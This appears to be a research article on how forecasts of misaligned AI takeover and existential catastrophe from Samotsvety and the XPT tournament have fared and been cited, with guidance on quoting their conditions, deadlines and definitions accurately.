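The eight-week project is a partial test of the idea. Its sceptics heard plenty of the worried side's arguments and barely changed their views, which suggests that hearing more arguments from one side isn't enough to convert people. The result could also mean that the institute had recruited, and listened to, the sort of people who would normally have left the discussion.

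### How their forecasts of AI have fared

Forecasters have no long-range track record, and it is unclear whether short-range accuracy can stand in for one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 XPT questions that have resolved. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with views about existential risk. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

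Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Across four benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI researchers were also far off on some questions.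 In December 2024, their median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prizes was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that one survey's median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The survey's median for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 points too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that superforecasters' most common best guess for AI's importance has changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

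Superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's premises show why it doesn't follow that they are also underestimating takeover. They gave APS-AI an 80% chance by 2070, and raising this to 100% would only increase the product of all six premises from about 0.21% to 0.26%. Most of their optimism is about whether AI failures would get very large and whether people would recover from them, which maths benchmarks don't test. The XPT superforecasters had more to correct, since they doubted that AGI would come, but even assuming AGI by 2070, they gave extinction only a 1% chance by 2100.

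The misses still matter because the sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about how well society would respond to dangerous AI, and faster progress leaves less time to respond. Forecasters who have underestimated the pace of AI progress for four years should also be very uncertain about a date like 2450.

### Extinction and disempowerment in a 2026 survey

In February 2026, people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, gave their probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 public answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%.

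The match with Samotsvety's figure is a coincidence. This question doesn't specify a cause, so nuclear war could count as the cause, and it includes extinction without a takeover. Most of the people asked also work on these risks because they already think them serious.

Several respondents wanted to distinguish extinction from disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and said such a future might not be bad. Another would not call a future disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even if no present-day humans were around. A third expected ceding control to go badly and thought extinction would quite likely follow.

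## Citing the figures without changing their meaning

Citing the Samotsvety forecasts in a single sentence means leaving something out, and some omissions distort the figures far more than others. Dropping "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe" from the 25% overstates the risk by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Dropping "given AGI by 2070" from the 38% overstates it much more, because the chance that AGI arrives by then *and* leads to catastrophe is only about 20% on the rough conversion above.

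### The newsletter's "four fifths"

The newsletter Future Matters summarised the forecasts in 2022. It included the condition on the 38% but left out the condition on the 25%, giving only the deadline. It also described the event behind the 25% as "existential catastrophe via misaligned AI takeover". The survey question said only "misaligned AI takeover", though the extra words fit the way Lifland uses the term.

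The newsletter also put roughly four fifths of the group's overall AI risk down to takeover. Samotsvety published no such share. The sum behind it is in the comments, where Lifland was correcting an earlier version. That version had apparently divided 25 by 38, which gives about two thirds. Lifland objected that the 38% assumes AGI arrives and the 25% doesn't, and suggested dividing twice:

0.25 / 0.81 ≈ 31%, and 0.31 / 0.38 ≈ 82%.

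An editor accepted the mistake and promised a correction.

The new calculation is better than the old one, but it still assumes that every takeover is an existential catastrophe. It also assumes that the risk given TAI by 2100 equals the risk given AGI by 2070, although Lifland's own forecasts imply that earlier arrival is more dangerous. Finally, the 38% includes takeovers after 2100, which the 31% excludes.

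These errors don't all bias the figure in the same direction, so it is hard to say whether 82% is too high or too low. The same calculation for the five forecasters who weren't highly engaged in effective altruism before joining gives about 71%. It is safer to cite the footnote in Samotsvety's post where Lifland gives "most weight" to takeover but doesn't give a number.

Lifland, who ran the survey, drops the condition when he calls the 25% "unconditional" in his correction. That shorthand is reasonable in a discussion of whether AI arrives, but it would be wrong in a table of forecasts.

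### A comparison made without the definitions

In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the XPT's AI results, a reader compared Samotsvety's 25% with the tournament's 2.13% and asked how far to trust the group's AI timelines, given the gap. The reader quoted Samotsvety's question in full, including its condition, and linked to the post, but admitted not having checked how either Samotsvety or the tournament defined its event.

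The comment makes a harmless error in giving the number of Samotsvety forecasters as 13, when it was 11. It makes a more serious one in calling 2.13% the XPT's forecast, because that is only the superforecasters' median. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% for the same event, so Samotsvety's figure is almost twelve times the superforecasters' but about twice the experts'. Samotsvety and the XPT also forecast different events.

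One person replied with reasons for trusting each side. The reasons for trusting the XPT superforecasters were their larger number and their incentives. The tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say, because nobody can yet check an answer about 2100. The superforecasters who scored best on this also gave the lowest risks. The same person guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about the question for longer and had deeper technical expertise. Lifland had said only that about five of the eleven had some level of AI expertise.

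The person who replied hadn't studied the definitions either, but thought that the two forecasts were hard to compare directly and that the gap was too large for definitions alone to explain. That seems right for the superforecasters.

### Citations elsewhere

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* cites Samotsvety's figures most carefully. It lists the group's later forecasts of when AGI will arrive (31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100), dates each one to 21 January 2023 and quotes the group's definition of AGI in a footnote, so readers can see what the numbers mean without opening another page.

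Hadshar's companion piece on AI risk has a table of outside forecasts that omits the 25%. Differing definitions are unlikely to be the reason, since the extinction rows include Carlsmith's 5% for existential catastrophe, with a footnote giving the definition. The table also has a useful precedent for converting the 38%. It lists a 5.8% risk by 2070 from the Future Fund, whose published answer was conditional on AGI. A footnote explains that Hadshar inferred the 5.8%, assuming that the probability of AGI rises linearly from 2043 to 2100.

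Epoch AI's review of AI timelines gives Samotsvety's median year for AGI as 2043. The group's own post gives 2041, the mean of the years by which eight forecasters thought AGI was 50% likely. The median of those eight years is 2038, and a straight line between the group's probabilities for 2030 and 2050 crosses 50% in about 2042. These differences matter little because the eight answers range from 2034 to 2060, but "a median of 2043" looks more exact than it is.

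*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, also gives 2043 as Samotsvety's median. It puts the group's chance of AGI by 2030 at 28%, where the group's post has 31%. The shared 2043 suggests that RAND took the figures from Epoch's review or another secondary source. A drafting error is also possible, since language models drafted most of the report and people checked the facts. The passage does not cite the group's takeover forecast.

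*X-Risk Scenarios*, an appendix to a textbook chapter published by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, cites Samotsvety as giving a 30% chance of an AI-induced catastrophe that kills more than 95% of humanity, with individual forecasts from 8% to 71%. This matches none of the five answers from 2022. None of those questions was about deaths, and the individual forecasts ranged from 3% to 91.5% for takeover and from 4% to 98% for existential catastrophe. The 30% may come from a separate exercise, but the textbook gives no date, deadline or condition for it, so it shouldn't be treated as a version of the 25% or the 38%.

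The textbook also calls Samotsvety the world's leading "super forecasting group". Readers could easily think this means all its members are superforecasters. Of the eleven people who answered in 2022, four were superforecasters by 2023.

Lists of "p(doom)" figures, people's estimates of the probability that AI leads to disaster, make all these problems worse because they give little besides a name and a number. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, kept by a group that campaigns to pause AI development, warns that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon. Its own definition of doom includes takeover, social collapse after a cyberattack and a nuclear war caused by AI. On the question-and-answer site AISafety.info, *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* opens with estimates not of extinction but of "existential catastrophe", ranging from under 1% to over 90%.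 Readers who saw Samotsvety's 38% in that setting would probably take it as the chance that everyone dies.

Most of the people citing the 2022 forecasts belong to effective altruism or work on AI safety. A reader of the original post expected this, commenting that reports like it would be valuable where people care about credibility and prestige, but that nobody could cite this one there and be taken seriously. The reader thought that publishing it on a preprint server or an established institution's website would solve the problem. Lifland replied that this might be worth doing but, citing a distaste for academic credentialism, thought someone else would be better suited to it, and offered to help with funding and review. The group's website has a dated copy of the post, which is the best version to cite.

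### Why the date matters

The 25% and 38% figures are more than four years old and predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. The 2022 post therefore can't support the present-tense claim "Samotsvety thinks there is a 25% chance".

The group revisited its AGI timelines on 21 January 2023, at Epoch's request. Comparing the new numbers directly with the old ones can mislead, because several things had changed at once.

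| | September 2022 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of AGI | AI that changes the world as much as cheap replacements for all human labour would | AI that can pass an adversarial Turing test |
| Number of forecasts | 11 | 8 |
| How they were combined | Highest and lowest dropped, then geometric mean of odds | Plain mean |
| AGI by 2030 | Not asked | 31% |
| AGI by late 2042 | 32% | About 50%, by interpolation |
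| AGI by 2050 | Not asked | 63% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 81% |

In an adversarial Turing test, judges do their best to identify the AI, while the people competing against it do their best to prove they are human. These people must be in the top 5% for general knowledge and can consult experts. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the people. Samotsvety told its forecasters to follow the spirit of this definition and not get stuck on edge cases.

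The change of definition could have moved the forecasts either way. The group acknowledged that judges might still be able to spot an AI long after it had become enormously capable and valuable. A reader of the update pointed out that an AI could also pass the test and still have little economic effect because of regulation or high running costs.

The new averaging method didn't cause the rise. Applying the 2022 rule to the eight published forecasts for 2100 gives 82%. The participants had changed a little, though the group described the two sets as very similar.

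Samotsvety called its earlier forecasts "a bit lower" than the new ones. That is fair for 2100, where the difference is eight percentage points, but less so for late 2042, where it is about eighteen. The group said it had spent more time on the arguments and with current AI systems, and now relied more on picturing progress year by year and less on statistical base rates. Some of the rise is therefore probably a change of mind, but the definition makes it impossible to say how much.

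The 2030 figure also depends on whether China blockades or invades Taiwan. The group thought AGI by then would be roughly 20% more likely if China did neither, but called this estimate highly uncertain.

The figure 81% is easy to misread because it appears in both posts with different meanings. In September 2022 it was the chance of TAI by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe. In January 2023 it was the chance of an AI that could pass the Turing test by 2100, without that assumption.

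The January update has no new figure for takeover. Multiplying the old 38% by a probability from one of the update's timelines would combine two definitions of AGI and two sets of forecasters, and the result wouldn't be a Samotsvety forecast from either date.

A later post does include a risk figure, but for another event. In October 2024, Samotsvety (2024) published probabilities that various causes would each kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. The figure for AI was 10%, from six answers between 1% and 40%. One forecaster reached 40% as follows:

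- a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and a 70% chance of a million deaths if it comes;
- a 60% chance of no superintelligence, and a 20% chance of a million deaths anyway.

Together these give 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%. The forecaster counted misuse and wars fought with AI as well as takeovers. In the post, one event could count under several headings, so an AI-designed bioweapon used in a world war would count towards AI, biological weapons and war.

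Samotsvety's 25% and 10% estimates cover different events and periods, so it would be a mistake to cite them as a drop in the group's estimate. The 10% excludes bloodless takeovers and anything after 2034, but it could include a war fought with AI even if there was no takeover. The AI entry refers readers to the 2022 forecasts and the 2023 update, so the group doesn't seem to have meant the 10% as a replacement.

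### What a citation needs

- **Event:** misaligned takeover for the 25%, any existential catastrophe from AI for the 38%. Neither means extinction.
- **Deadline:** 2100 for the 25%, none for the 38%.
- **Condition:** no catastrophe before APS-AI for the 25%, AGI by 2070 for the 38%.
- **Forecasters:** eleven.
- **Range:** 3–91.5% for the 25%, 4–98% for the 38%.
- **Date:** September 2022.

"APS-AI" needs a brief explanation. The original post explained it only through a link, and one reader searched the page for what the letters stand for and couldn't find it.

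These two sentences include everything on the list:

> In September 2022, eleven Samotsvety forecasters gave a combined 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, assuming no catastrophe before AI capable of planning and strategy at a high level (individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%).

> In September 2022, eleven Samotsvety forecasters gave a combined 38% chance that AI would eventually cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070 (individual answers ranged from 4% to 98%).

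Shorter versions tend to go wrong in these ways:

| Figure | Faulty version | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | "If we build advanced AI, there is a 25% chance that it takes over by 2100." | Assumes that advanced AI arrives. The rough figure for that case is 31%. |
| 25% | "Forecasters see a 25% chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100." | Turns takeover into extinction. People could survive a takeover. |
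| 38% | "Forecasters see a 38% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070." | Drops the condition and makes AGI's deadline the catastrophe's deadline. |
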